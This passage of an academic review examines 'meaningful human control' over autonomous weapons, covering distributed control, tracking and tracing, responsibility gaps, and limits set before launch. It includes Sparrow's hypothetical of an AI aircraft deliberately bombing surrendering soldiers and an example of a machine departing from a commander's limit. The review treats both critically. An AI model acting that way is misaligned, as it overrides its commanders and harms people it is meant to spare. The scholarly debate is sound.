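To find the compound, the pilot only has to fly to the preset coordinates. At the "fix" step a crew would normally confirm the target's identity, but here the pilot can't see the target and relies on the aircraft's systems and the earlier checks. Tracking a building takes no effort. At the "target" step the pilot needs only to have loaded the coordinates, and may be able to strike without further approval if the risk to civilians is low. Once the aircraft is close enough, its computer suggests when to release the bomb, and the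 pilot presses the switch. Others may have to assess the bomb's effects later. The pilot doesn't gather intelligence about the target or analyse the law at any point.

It is debatable whether this pilot exercises meaningful human control. Pressing a switch at a computer's prompt looks like the empty gesture that Roff and Moyes refused to count as control, but the pilot also expects a particular effect on a known target. Ekelhof thinks this may be the wrong question. The pilot's act is only one part of a process in which people at many stages set objectives, approve targets, estimate harm, choose weapons and impose restrictions. She calls this "distributed control" and wants states to ask who should control which decisions. The idea of meaningful human control could still help set a minimum standard, but a treaty based on a misunderstanding of targeting might weaken existing law.

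Ekelhof's case is good evidence that the person who releases a weapon need not be the person who controls the attack. It does not show that an attack needs no judgement about the individual target, because somebody examined the compound, which cannot move. Ekelhof notes that pilots sent against unexpected targets sometimes know neither what the target is nor why they are striking it, but even then somebody else has picked it out. With a weapon like the Harpy, nobody has judged the individual radar, however many planners are involved.

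Distributed control is therefore a useful extension of meaningful human control if one can still name a person who made each judgement the attack required. Without that condition, almost any armed force would meet the standard, including one that bombs carelessly, because all armed forces divide their work among many people.

### Control without physical control

Roff (2024) has since objected, in *Magnifying human confusion*, to how people read the concept she helped to develop. She insists that meaningful human control refers to "processes and rules created, instituted, and governed by humans", which apply before, during and after a war, and that it was never an argument for direct physical control over weapons. Like Crootof, she also warns against putting control ahead of safety, because requiring a human finger on the trigger could lead armed forces to prefer an unguided mortar to a more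 accurate autonomous weapon.

This clarification removes a weak version of the demand for control, but it leaves open which processes and rules are good enough. Humans could also make a rule that allowed a weapon to search a city for a week. Roff acknowledges that the real difficulty is how much authority over the use of force people may delegate.

*Autonomous control is human control*, an ICRC blog post that grew out of a 2018 roundtable, similarly treats a weapon's control system as a means of human control, because humans write the software instructions that determine when the weapon attacks. On this view, a commander who uses an autonomous weapon replaces a decision made during the attack with a decision process that people specified earlier, rather than handing a decision to a machine. The post adds that control is meaningful only if it ensures that the operation follows the commander's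 intent and the law, which may require a person to stay in or on the loop.

A reader asked in the comments how programmers could control a weapon that learns things they did not anticipate. The reply was that developers would have to limit in advance what the weapon could learn, but it left open whether each significant new behaviour would need its own legal review. Human authorship of the software is a poor test of control on its own, because programmers may not foresee what a learning system will do, and they also make ordinary errors, such as writing software that mistakes an ambulance for a military truck.

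### Guidance control, tracking and tracing

A better test would specify how a weapon's behaviour must relate to what people have reason to do. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) derive such a test from the philosophy of free will, starting with compatibilism, the view that people can be responsible for their actions even though those actions have ordinary causes.

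John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, whose compatibilist theory they adapt, argue that a person is responsible for an action only if they have "guidance control" over it. The mental process behind the action must be moderately responsive to reasons, meaning that in a wide enough range of situations it enables the person to recognise strong reasons for or against acting and to act on them. A man whose agoraphobia stops him from going outside to help an injured stranger fails this condition, because he recognises the reason to help but cannot act on it.

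The process must also be the person's own. The person has to see that their decisions affect the world and that others may praise or blame them for it. A brainwashed person fails this condition, even if their behaviour responds to somebody else's reasons.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an autonomous weapon as part of the process through which people act, so they can turn each condition for responsible action into a condition for meaningful human control.

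| Condition for guidance control | Condition for meaningful human control |
|---|---|
| The process behind the action responds to reasons | Tracking: the system responds to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances |
| The process is the person's own | Tracing: at least one person who designs or uses the system understands what it can do and what effects it may have, and understands that others may hold them morally responsible for those effects |

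They take the term "tracking" from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who argued that a belief counts as knowledge only if it would change when the facts changed. Suppose an officer uses a method M to find out whether P is true, where P is the claim that children are present at a target. M tracks P if both of these statements hold:

- If P were false, M would not indicate that children are present.
- If P were true, M would indicate that children are present.

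These statements are about what would happen in other circumstances, so a good record is not enough to establish them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that reliably distinguished wolves from huskies by detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf photographs. It would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. A munition that had learned to recognise military trucks by the mud on their sides would have the same defect.

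The condition requires the system to track the facts and to act on the moral reasons those facts give people. If its users have reason to spare a truck carrying wounded soldiers, the system must behave differently when it encounters one. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow people to set a reasonable threshold of reliability for each purpose, so the system need not be infallible.

The relevant reasons may belong to designers, legislators or policymakers as well as the operator. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) describes later work by Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, who distinguish reasons by how close they are to the action. The intention to brake now is a proximal reason, while longer-term and more general aims are distal reasons. A system can follow proximal reasons perfectly and still fail to follow distal ones. For example, a weapon might hit the exact vehicle its operator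 chose and, by doing so, defeat the larger aim of protecting the town.

Drunk driving illustrates the idea behind tracing. A driver may be too drunk to control the car when it crashes, but is responsible because of the earlier choice to drink. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this reasoning to several people and machines. A pilot trapped by an automated system may be responsible for failing to check it before the flight. If the pilot did check it properly, the engineers or inspectors may be responsible instead. The tracing condition is also meant to prevent harm, since it requires someone who is able and motivated to act before anything goes wrong.

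### Why autonomous weapons fail these conditions

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven concluded in 2018 that the robotic weapons of the time could not satisfy the tracking condition. The weapons could not follow the reasoning about distinction, proportionality and necessity that the law requires of military personnel, and they were too inflexible to respond to morally important changes around them. In an unstructured environment, a weapon would have to tell civilians from combatants and from civilians who appear to have joined an armed resistance. A weapon that could start attacks there without supervision would not be under meaningful human control.

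Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also doubt that such weapons could satisfy the tracing condition. The legal scholar Mark Roorda had argued that NATO's targeting procedures were enough to keep control, even if nobody took part in the final stage of an attack. He reasoned that commanders who followed the procedures would use the weapon only where it behaved as intended, and that those who ignored them would be to blame for the result. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that people can exercise control from a distance, but do not think existing procedures guarantee it.

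Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, lists what a general would have to consider before using an autonomous drone. This includes the drone's accuracy and explosive power, whether it can comply with the law in that place, how much supervision it needs, whether staff could deactivate it immediately, whether an enemy could take it over, and how well its operators are trained. A general ordered to assess all this may still be unable to do so. Commanders who rely on computers may also come to feel less responsible for the results.

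Another of their cases helps to test Ekelhof's idea of distributed control. The programmers of a weapon know its limits but assume that commanders will take responsibility for its use. The commanders accept this responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. The organisation as a whole has the necessary understanding and sense of responsibility, but no single person has both, so the tracing condition fails. Spreading control over many people is therefore acceptable only if at least one of them has both.

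This limit is too easy to meet if read literally. One engineer who understood the weapon and accepted responsibility for its effects would satisfy it, even if the officer who launched the weapon understood nothing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give designers stricter and more sensible advice, which is to ensure that people along the whole chain can carry out their own tasks.

These failures need not be permanent. People can make a machine's task easier by changing its surroundings, as when road planners give self-driving cars a separate lane because the cars cannot safely interact with cyclists. An exclusion zone around a warship simplifies a missile defence system's task in much the same way. Whether a weapon satisfies the tracking condition therefore depends on its setting as well as its design. When a weapon fails the condition, armed forces may have reason to change how they use it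 instead of abandoning it.

### The responsibility gap

The tracing condition is meant to prevent a "responsibility gap", in which a machine causes harm and no moral agent is responsible. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, treats avoiding such gaps as the purpose of meaningful human control. The best-known argument that autonomous weapons create them is in Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007).

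Sparrow imagines an aircraft controlled by sophisticated artificial intelligence that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and are trying to surrender. The machine has not made a mistake. It may have calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much, or it may have wanted to frighten other soldiers. A human who did this would face a charge of war crimes. Sparrow's argument has five steps:

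1. An army can fight justly only if somebody can justly be held responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. The people who designed and programmed the machine are not responsible for what it chose to do.
3. Nor is the officer who ordered its use.
4. Nor is the machine.
5. It is therefore unethical to use such machines in war.

Sparrow bases the demand for a responsible person on respect for the enemy. Killing people without anyone answering for it treats them "like vermin", and their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why they died. The demand also has a practical basis, because courts cannot deter war crimes if there is nobody to prosecute. Sparrow accepts that every war involves accidents for which nobody is responsible, so the demand excludes only weapons for which it is typically impossible to hold anyone responsible.

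If the designers warned the army that the machine sometimes attacks the wrong targets, responsibility passes to those who use it anyway. More importantly, a machine that learns from experience may make choices that its designers could not predict or control. Sparrow compares blaming the designers for these choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

The officer's responsibility is harder to settle. An artillery commander accepts the risk that some shells will land off target and is responsible if they do. Sparrow thinks this model suits existing autonomous weapons but not a machine that really chooses its own targets, because the more freely it chooses, the less fair it is to blame the officer for its choices.

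Sparrow argues that holding the machine itself responsible makes sense only if people can punish it, and that punishing it requires that it can suffer in a way that would arouse sympathy or remorse in humans. A machine with that capacity would be a moral person, so sending it to war would no longer achieve the aim of sparing soldiers' lives.

Sparrow compares these machines to child soldiers, who are independent enough that their commanders do not fully control them but too immature to be responsible for what they do. An army that uses such machines must either hold no one responsible for the deaths they cause or punish an officer for something the officer could not control.

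Sparrow's argument does not apply to existing weapons such as the Phalanx or the Harpy, because he concedes that they resemble other long-range weapons that may go astray. Requiring a person to approve every attack would avoid the problem for a while, but Sparrow expects the speed of combat and the vulnerability of communication links to push armies towards removing that person. Even if the person stays, the extent of their responsibility can be unclear, for example when a fighter pilot attacks an aircraft because a computer wrongly labelled it hostile.

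### Responsibility for the decision to deploy

An obvious reply is that somebody chose to send the machine into battle. Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, develop this reply using Sparrow's own comparison with child soldiers. Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted children in central Africa and made them fight. The children may not have been fully responsible for the killings they committed, but Kony and his adult lieutenants plainly were. It is negligent to give someone a dangerous task they are not competent to perform, even if they are nearly competent. An adult who lets a learner driver take the car out alone is negligent for the same reason.

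Simpson and Müller accept that responsibility gaps can exist elsewhere. If two ten-year-olds commit a murder that their parents could not reasonably have foreseen, perhaps nobody is fully responsible. But armies train, arm and deploy their machines deliberately, so senior officers and politicians will usually be responsible for unjust killings by nearly autonomous robots.

This reply works best when the killing was foreseeable, as it was with Kony's soldiers. Sparrow could describe a machine that had passed every test and operated lawfully for years before it bombed the surrendering column. Its commander would not have been negligent in any ordinary sense.

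Simpson and Müller deal with such cases by separating responsibility from blame. Engineers design a bridge to withstand certain loads, temperatures and earthquakes, and they call the required degree of reliability its "tolerance level". If the bridge collapses after rain so heavy that it falls once in 300 years, nobody may have done anything wrong, because the money for a stronger bridge could have done more good elsewhere. In a slightly different case, a drug company is responsible for selling a malaria drug that it knows will cause hallucinations in a few patients, but it may not be to blame for the hallucinations. Simpson and Müller think autonomous weapons can create a similar gap in blame. They think the important moral question is whether these weapons distribute risk fairly, and that public authorities have a duty to regulate how reliable the weapons must be.

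This distinction answers part of Sparrow's argument. A government can accept responsibility for a death, explain it to the relatives and pay compensation without admitting a crime. But a criminal conviction requires a guilty person, and here there may be none. Crootof's point about careful operators who lack criminal intent leads to the same result. That rules out the weapon if justice in war requires someone to blame for every wrongful killing, but not if it requires only someone who must answer for it. Sparrow's phrase "accepting responsibility" suggests the weaker requirement, while the war crimes example suggests the stronger one.

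Others reject the idea that a machine could be too independent for its users to be responsible but not independent enough to be responsible itself. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, a reply in the journal that published Sparrow's article, argues that his case rests on an incoherent assumption and that autonomous weapons are not morally problematic in principle. Sparrow can point to children as fairly good evidence that such intermediate beings exist, but this does not show that adults who arm children escape responsibility.

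Tracing makes the presence of a suitable person a condition for using the weapon, rather than proving that someone is always responsible. A machine as unpredictable as Sparrow's would fail this condition because nobody could understand its possible effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven can therefore agree with Sparrow about that machine and still allow autonomous weapons whose limits their users properly understand.

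### A thermostat and a gun fired into the air

Wood thinks that tracking and tracing provide "a solid philosophical grounding" for meaningful human control, but that tracking requires too much of machines. Wood gives the example of setting an office thermostat to 72°F. A colleague who may become ill if the room is too cold then comes to a meeting, which gives Wood a moral reason to raise the temperature. The thermostat cannot respond to that reason, but it still seems to be under Wood's control.

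In case someone objects that a thermostat is merely automatic, Wood imagines a "smart" one that uses sensors and machine learning to keep the room feeling like 72°F to its owner. On the day of the meeting, Wood is wearing a thick sweater, so the thermostat cools the room, which is bad for the colleague. Wood argues that the thermostat would still be under control even if its owner could change the settings only early in the morning, and that the owner has simply failed in a moral duty, perhaps by forgetting it.

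One answer is that the condition applies to the person and the machine together. *Meaningful human control* (2021), a paper on how to build the tracking and tracing conditions into AI systems, applies it to a "human-AI system". On this reading, an ordinary thermostat passes if its owner can notice the colleague's discomfort and turn up the heat. The morning-only thermostat may also pass if the owner knew about the visit in advance, because a person can be responsive to reasons in general and still forget one. But if the colleague arrives unexpectedly at noon, neither the owner nor the machine can adjust the temperature. A defender of tracking should accept that the owner no longer controls the temperature in the way that matters to the colleague.

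Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could also say that the thermostat tracks the reasons its owner had for setting it. They say something similar about a commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the law and uses it for an unlawful attack anyway. The weapon responds to the commander's bad reasons, so they consider it under meaningful human control.

This second answer creates a difficulty for their account. They argue that autonomous weapons fail the tracking condition because the weapons cannot follow the reasoning the law requires. But if a commander's actual reasons are enough, a commander who does not care about the law can satisfy the condition more easily than one who does. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* describes a proposal to avoid this by counting only normative reasons, the considerations that favour an action, and not whatever motivates the person. The unlawful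 commander then lacks meaningful control over a weapon that does exactly what the commander wants, and Wood can raise the thermostat example again. The proposal better fits the purpose of protecting potential victims, though it moves "control" further from its everyday meaning.

Wood also considers a person who fires a gun blindly into the air. The shooter cannot control where each bullet lands, but Wood argues that they clearly have meaningful control over the gun and are using it negligently and criminally. Denying this would imply that control disappears whenever the wind moves a bullet.

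A defender of the tracking condition can distinguish control over the gun from control over what the bullets hit. The shooter decides whether the gun fires, but the bullets will land in the same places whether or not children are there, which is why firing it is negligent. Wind does not remove control in this way, because a marksman who allows for it can still hold fire or aim elsewhere when a child appears. The condition requires only a reasonable degree of reliability, so a small deflection does not violate it. The blind-fire case therefore does little to undermine the tracking condition, but it shows how much the condition depends on a threshold that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave others to set.

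Wood objects more generally that no law requires weapons to respond to reasons, because weapons execute processes and do not make decisions. Wood borrows a distinction between the "policy loop", in which people set the rules a weapon follows, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out, and argues that human control over the policy loop is what matters. This is part of a wider argument that such weapons can extend their users' will. Wood assumes that people have ultimate control over the program, and so excludes weapons that continue to learn in the field.

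Suppose a commander carelessly sends a munition to search a town when it cannot distinguish delivery lorries from military trucks. Wood would say that the commander controls the weapon but uses it negligently. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would say that the weapon is not under meaningful human control in that town. All three would condemn the launch, but Wood would place the fault entirely in the commander's conduct, while Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would also point to the weapon's inability to tell the vehicles apart.

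### From human control to human command

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) propose replacing control with command. They credit Devitt with introducing the term in 2023. Devitt's version uses "advanced control directives", which set limits in advance on what a machine may do in various situations, much as patients leave instructions about their future medical care. Hepworth and colleagues base theirs on mission command, an originally Prussian practice that many Western armies have adopted. A commander states a mission's purpose, desired result and limits, and subordinates decide how to achieve that result.

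They argue that close supervision wastes the advantages of an autonomous machine because it slows decisions and depends on communication links that an enemy can disrupt. A machine that understands its commander's intent could continue without the link. The commander would still decide the purpose of the mission and how much risk to accept.

Their fictional example is a medical evacuation. A driverless vehicle has to take an unconscious soldier to a field hospital, and it offers the commander three routes. The commander chooses a partly covered one, tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed, and asks it to report any change of route that would add more than 5 per cent to the journey time. A fallen tree then forces a detour that would add 7 per cent. The vehicle tries to report this, but its message does not get through, so it takes the detour on its own. The commander approves the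 decision when the message arrives.

Hepworth and colleagues define meaningful human control as direct oversight with the ability to intervene. Ekelhof, Roff, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use broader ideas of control, which could already cover a commander who sets a mission's purpose and limits. The proposal is more distinctive in allowing a machine to interpret its orders and depart from a specific limit to serve their general purpose. That seems reasonable for an ambulance on a blocked road, but if a weapon left its assigned area to pursue a truck, the commander's later approval would not help the people in the truck.

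The proposal also depends on an answer to Sparrow. Hepworth and colleagues say that "a chain of responsibility is always present", because a series of human decisions leads to the deployment of any such machine. This resembles Simpson and Müller's reply and has the same weakness when a well-tested machine does something nobody could reasonably have foreseen. Mission command makes the problem worse, because it gives subordinates freedom on the understanding that they will answer for how they use it. Unlike a lieutenant who kills prisoners while carrying out a lawful order, a machine cannot be tried in court.

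Hepworth and colleagues accept that the mutual trust mission command relies on does not extend to machines. A commander can only have confidence in a machine, and gains it through testing and training. They want to secure accountability at the level of the military unit, through its shared controls and norms. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's case of the programmers and commanders is a reason for caution about this approach, because a unit can have all the necessary knowledge even if nobody in it both understands the machine and accepts responsibility for what it does.

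## The argument that the concerns are about how weapons are employed

If people control an autonomous weapon mainly through what they decide before launch, its worst failures may come from bad decisions at that stage. Someone who sends a weapon into a town where it cannot tell soldiers from civilians has misused it, much as someone can misuse a bomb by dropping it on a market. States could then deal with the concerns by regulating how armed forces employ these weapons. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

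1. The law and ethics of targeting apply to attacks, not to weapons.
2. Almost every autonomous weapon has some permissible use.
3. People can confine a weapon to its permissible uses before they launch it.
4. The concerns therefore call for limits on how armed forces employ autonomous weapons, not for limits on the weapons.

Wood is the main defender of all three premises. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* defends the claim about attacks by arguing that the law imposes duties "on belligerents, not their equipment". A rifle cannot tell a soldier from a civilian, but it does not have to, because that is the duty of the person who fires it. The paper also argues that autonomous weapons have many permissible uses. In *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, Wood argues that people can set the necessary limits in advance.

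Heller (2023) argues in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* that an autonomous weapon does not decide whom to kill, because it only applies rules that people have programmed. In Heller's view, the decision to kill belongs to whoever determined which kinds of people and objects the weapon would attack. This view also supports the argument that the concerns are about how weapons are employed, because if it is right, there is always a human choice to assess, even when nobody chose the individual target.

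The approach also has support within the armed forces. *A Human-Centric Framework* (Deveraux, 2026), a US Army War College study, sets out principles for employing lethal autonomous weapons.

Permissible uses are easy to find for most existing autonomous weapons, because their makers designed them to destroy military objects. Wood points out that a weapon could not reasonably mistake a civilian vessel for a warship, that military aircraft fly far faster than airliners, and that an incoming missile can only be hostile. Soldiers in a war between states usually wear uniforms, which a machine can learn to recognise. Where fighters look like civilians, Wood suggests a cautious target profile that covers only people who are using weapons against friendly forces or civilians. The weapon would then not attack a lookout, or a man directing mortar fire by phone, even though the law may allow it.

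The premise that autonomous weapons have permissible uses is therefore plausible, but it doesn't establish much by itself, since an anti-personnel mine also has a permissible use on an empty, fenced frontier. The argument depends mostly on the claim that people can restrict an autonomous weapon to its permissible uses.

### Setting limits before launch

Wood describes several limits that users can set in advance:

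- **Area.** A weapon with a range of five miles cannot attack a city fifty miles away, and its users can confine it to a much smaller zone where they expect no civilians.
- **Time.** Users can program the weapon to switch itself off after an hour. They can also launch it at night, when farmers have gone home but enemy tanks are still in the fields.
- **Payload.** A weapon that carries a single grenade cannot bring down a multi-storey building, whatever it mistakes for a target.
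- **Target profile.** Users choose which sensor readings count as a match and how close the match must be. They can also load a list of markings that rule out an attack.

A profile can combine several sensors. Wood imagines an anti-tank weapon that attacks only if radar, sound and ground vibration all indicate a tank. Adding sensors usually makes a mistake less likely, but how much less depends on what they measure. A bulldozer is heavy and loud like a tank, so a camera may help more than another sensor for weight or noise. Extra conditions can also keep the weapon from attacking real targets. A tank on soft ground may cause so little vibration that the users have to turn the vibration sensor off.

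These choices give people control over what Wood, following Sean Welsh, calls the "policy loop", even when nobody is in the "firing loop". Wood calls a weapon under such control a "will-extending" system. For example, a soldier who wants to destroy every armoured vehicle in one map square might launch a weapon that can do so. The soldier meant to destroy each vehicle the weapon destroys, despite never having seen it. Besides launching the weapon, the user must understand it well enough to foresee roughly what it will do. Wood contrasts these weapons with "will-offloading" systems, such as decision-support software that leads people to give up their own judgement.

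A will-extending weapon may still hit something its user wanted to spare. Wood compares its user to a soldier who throws a grenade into a building that enemies are firing from, knowing that civilians might be inside. If civilians die, the soldier did not want their deaths but did control the grenade. The comparison is fair with respect to control, but it leaves open whether throwing the grenade was right, which depends on how likely the soldier thought it was that civilians were there.

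Wood (2024), in *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, also argues that a weapon's reliability depends on the task, the place and the user. A rifle that seldom jams in a temperate forest may jam often in a sandy desert, unless a trained marine keeps the sand out. Anti-radiation missiles generally attack the strongest radio source in their search area and cannot distinguish a military radar from a civilian one. If such a missile hits a civilian radar, Wood says, the error was predictable and happened because somebody negligently used the missile in the wrong place.

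MacIntosh (2021), in *Fire and Forget*, gives reasons for sometimes not having a person check the target at the last moment. A commander may judge best while planning, before the confusion of battle, and an enemy might take over the weapon through the radio link needed to recall it. MacIntosh would replace meaningful human control with "meaningful moral control", which requires that the right thing happens, whether a person or a machine brings it about.

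MacIntosh assumes a rational user with morally acceptable aims and the best information available. Even this user may have reason to reconsider, for example after learning that many more people will die than expected. Without a link to the weapon, the user cannot then change what it does.

### An invented example: tanks and bulldozers

A made-up example shows how much the setting can matter. Suppose an anti-tank weapon attacks 90 per cent of the tanks it meets, but also attacks 30 per cent of the bulldozers because it mistakes them for tanks. A force could send it into open country at night or to a road beside a building site by day.

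| | Open country at night | Near a building site by day |
|---|---|---|
| Tanks the weapon meets | 10 | 2 |
| Bulldozers it meets, on average | 0.1 | 8 |
| Attacks on tanks, on average | 9 | 1.8 |
| Attacks on bulldozers, on average | 0.03 | 2.4 |
| Share of attacks that hit the wrong kind of vehicle | 0.3% | 57% |

The average number of attacks on bulldozers per mission is the mistake rate multiplied by the number of bulldozers the weapon meets. At night this is 0.3 × 0.1, or about one mistaken attack every 33 missions. By day it is 0.3 × 8, or 2.4 per mission. With these error rates, the weapon attacks more bulldozers than tanks whenever it meets more than three bulldozers for each tank.

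The same weapon can thus be fairly safe on one mission and terrible on another, so a lawyer who knew only the two error rates could not say whether a given attack would be lawful. Even the numbers in the table are not fully enough to decide this, because the law sets no permitted ratio of mistakes to hits. The commander must also consider who is likely to be in the bulldozers, how important the tanks are and whether another weapon would do less harm. But it would be very hard to justify the daytime mission for the sake of two tanks.

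Changing the setting is also far more effective here than improving the weapon. Engineers would have to cut the mistake rate from 30 per cent to less than 0.1 per cent for the daytime mission to have as few mistakes per tank attacked as the night mission. The force can achieve the same result by waiting until dark and sending the weapon somewhere else.

However, the calculation is only as accurate as the force's knowledge of the area. If a road crew is working at night with four bulldozers, the average number of mistaken attacks rises from 0.03 to 1.2, forty times as many as the commander expected. The weapon is as accurate as before, and the commander has kept to the chosen area and time.

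The example supports the employment argument but does not fully prove its conclusion, because the expected harm depends on the weapon's own mistake rate as well as the number of bulldozers, which depends on how the force uses the weapon. A state could reasonably regulate both.

### Weapons that nobody can direct

Article 51(4) of Additional Protocol I appears to count against the claim that the law applies only to attacks, because two of the three kinds of indiscriminate attack it lists refer to properties of the weapon. Wood replies that a weapon's limitations matter because they restrict the attacks a person may carry out with it. If the user can direct an autonomous weapon at a military objective and limit its effects, the article does not prohibit the weapon.

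Wood tests this reading on a difficult case. An enemy command centre stands beside an office building in a city. Most of the people inside the centre are soldiers, but there are usually five to ten civilians, such as secretaries and cleaners. Wood assumes the centre is so important that up to twenty civilian deaths would be proportionate. The attacker can either drop a precision-guided bomb, which would kill everyone inside and might damage the offices, or send in a small autonomous drone with a gun.

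The drone recognises combat dress very reliably but is less good at recognising weapons. It may mistake a broom for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol. The attacker expects it to kill all the soldiers and three to five of the civilians.

One objection is that the civilians killed by the bomb would be incidental victims, whereas the drone would shoot particular civilians because it had classified them as targets. Wood answers that the attacker directs both weapons at the command centre and knows that both will kill civilians. In Wood's view, the drone itself cannot break the law, because an attack is an "act" of violence and a machine only executes a process. Wood concludes that the drone is lawful and that choosing the bomb would be illegal unless the attacker urgently needed to save the drone for another mission.

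Wood is right that the drone would do less harm. But calling the command centre the target probably does not settle whether the attack is lawful. Suppose a commander ordered soldiers to enter the building and shoot anyone holding a long, thin object. The order would probably be unlawful even if the commander called the building the target, because attackers must treat people as civilians in case of doubt. A commander who knowingly loads a similar target profile into a drone has given a similar instruction.

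The comparison with the bomb doesn't fully resolve this. The duty to choose the less harmful means applies to a choice between lawful options, so Wood must first show that using the drone is lawful. Some lawyers would say that even using the bomb breaches the principle of distinction, because the attacker knows that civilians in the building will die. Wood rejects that view because it would reward armies for placing civilians in their headquarters.

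This problem shows that the content of a target profile can matter legally even when the place and the larger objective are lawful. It does not undermine the use of autonomous weapons against tanks in empty countryside.

The claim that the law applies to attacks is also too broad. It fits the principle of distinction well, which is mainly what Wood defends, but states have banned some weapons outright, including blinding lasers. Obeying the law of targeting does not necessarily answer every moral concern either. In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) raise the possibility that even strict compliance could make autonomous weapons incompatible with the humanitarian ethos behind the law.

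### Surrender and injury after launch

A soldier who is a lawful target at launch may surrender or be badly wounded before the weapon arrives. Limiting where and for how long the weapon operates makes this less likely, but cannot rule it out if soldiers are present. The weapon must then be able to detect the change, or somebody must be able to stop the weapon.

In *Twenty seconds to comply*, Sparrow (2015) explains why recognising surrender may be difficult. A machine that can find a soldier must also notice that the soldier has dropped a rifle, left cover and raised both hands. The signals vary between countries and types of military unit, so Sparrow thinks recognising surrender ultimately means recognising an intention. Some enemies also pretend to surrender, which is a war crime known as perfidy. If a weapon spared everyone who made the right gesture, its targets could raise their hands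 until it left and then resume fighting.

Sparrow accepted that machines might one day manage all this but expected it to remain difficult for perhaps several decades. Computer vision has improved greatly since 2015, so detecting the gesture is probably now much easier than interpreting it.

Heller and Wood reply that the law protects a soldier who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender", usually through a recognised sign, and does not require attackers to read minds. Soldiers lay down their arms and raise their hands or show a white flag, warships lower their flags, and aircrews can waggle their aircraft's wings. Heller therefore treats detecting surrender as largely a matter of object recognition. Wood adds that some South Korean sentry weapons can reportedly demand surrender and recognise several signs of it.

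Heller also doubts that people are good at detecting false surrenders, since otherwise soldiers would have stopped using the trick long ago. A machine might detect a soldier reaching for a discarded weapon as quickly as a person would. It could also wait longer before firing because it has no instinct for self-preservation.

These replies answer the claim that recognising surrender always requires insight into another mind, but they are less convincing for weapons with poor sensors or very little time. A weapon that detects only engine noise would not register a white flag. A sentry gun can wait while a man walks forward with his hands up, but a munition diving at a vehicle may hit it before the crew can open a hatch.

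Injury is often harder to recognise than surrender. A wounded soldier who keeps fighting remains a lawful target, so the weapon would have to detect whether the person can still defend himself. Wood observes that human attackers need not all meet the same standard in practice. An infantryman in a trench may hear a wounded man scream and see that he has no weapon, while a pilot strafing the trench may be unable to do either. The law judges each by the information reasonably available to him at the time. Lawyers call this the Rendulic rule, after a case decided following the Second World War.

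Wood infers that an autonomous weapon is not unlawful merely because it makes injuries hard to see. But the pilot's situation differs from that of a commander who chose a weapon with poor sensors. If poor information always reduced an attacker's duties, a force could owe the enemy less by buying cheaper equipment. Wood partly guards against this by insisting that a weapon's limitations do not excuse breaking the law, and that they restrict where and when a force may use it.

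The law forbids fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors, a rule that Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019) stresses. Wood therefore concedes that autonomous weapons arguably need at least a minimal ability to recognise people who are out of the fight, unless users employ them in a way that makes this ability unnecessary. An example is a single strike that cannot kill people wounded by an earlier one.

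This concession creates a problem for one of Wood's examples. In *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, Wood suggests that a force could send an autonomous weapon to clear an enemy trench if it confined the weapon to that trench for a short time. Wood justifies this by noting that artillery crews may shell a trench without making a new judgement before each shell. But a weapon that moves along a trench shooting people may well come across men it has already wounded, or men who saw it coming and put up their hands.

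Sparrow distinguishes weapons on a "tight leash" from those on a "long leash" by how much opportunity they have to act independently between release and impact. The comparison with artillery works best for weapons on a tight leash, because little can change before they strike. A weapon that spends several minutes searching a trench for targets is more like a soldier sent to clear it, and a soldier would have to accept surrenders. The weapon would need to recognise surrender and incapacity to meet Wood's own condition, however small an area its users had confined it to.

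### Soldiers as the standard of comparison

Human soldiers also miss surrenders and shoot civilians by mistake. Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, therefore proposes a comparative test, under which a force may use an autonomous weapon in a combat situation only if the weapon can comply with the law there at least as well as human soldiers could. The state that wants to use the weapon has to prove that it meets this standard. Heller thinks machines may pass the test fairly soon in the air and at sea, but perhaps never in close fighting in a crowded city.

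The case for machines relies heavily on psychological research into human error. Fear, anger, exhaustion and prejudice distort soldiers' judgement, and training cannot fully prepare them because no exercise can make them realistically fear death. Developers can expose a machine to far more practice situations. Heller admits that machines have biases too, and that some cases still need human judgement. One example, from Human Rights Watch, is a frightened mother running after two children who are playing with toy guns near a soldier.

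In a reply to Heller's 2023 article, Schwarz and Renic object that he compares real soldiers with imaginary machines. One accuracy figure he cites, 94.78 per cent, comes from a company whose software sorted photographs of consumer goods. Another, nearly 95 per cent, comes from a promotional video for a product that detects concealed weapons in places such as shopping malls and hotels. Neither figure is much evidence of how accurate a weapon would be on a battlefield with smoke, camouflage and an enemy trying to deceive the sensors.

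In his later article, Heller accepts that companies' claims should be treated with caution. But he argues that data errors and gaps in testing count against a machine only if soldiers' equivalent failings are less serious. He also points out that evidence could prove his prediction wrong.

The test is sensible but hard to apply. Marta Bo, another critic to whom Heller replies, notes that there are few statistics on how often soldiers attack the wrong target. Trabucco and Heller also found no systematic comparison of soldiers and machines, and used two scenarios to sketch the research that such a comparison would require (*Beyond the Ban*, 2022). If a state cannot show how well its soldiers perform, it cannot prove that a machine does at least as well. Heller's rule about the burden of proof would then keep many weapons out of use for now.

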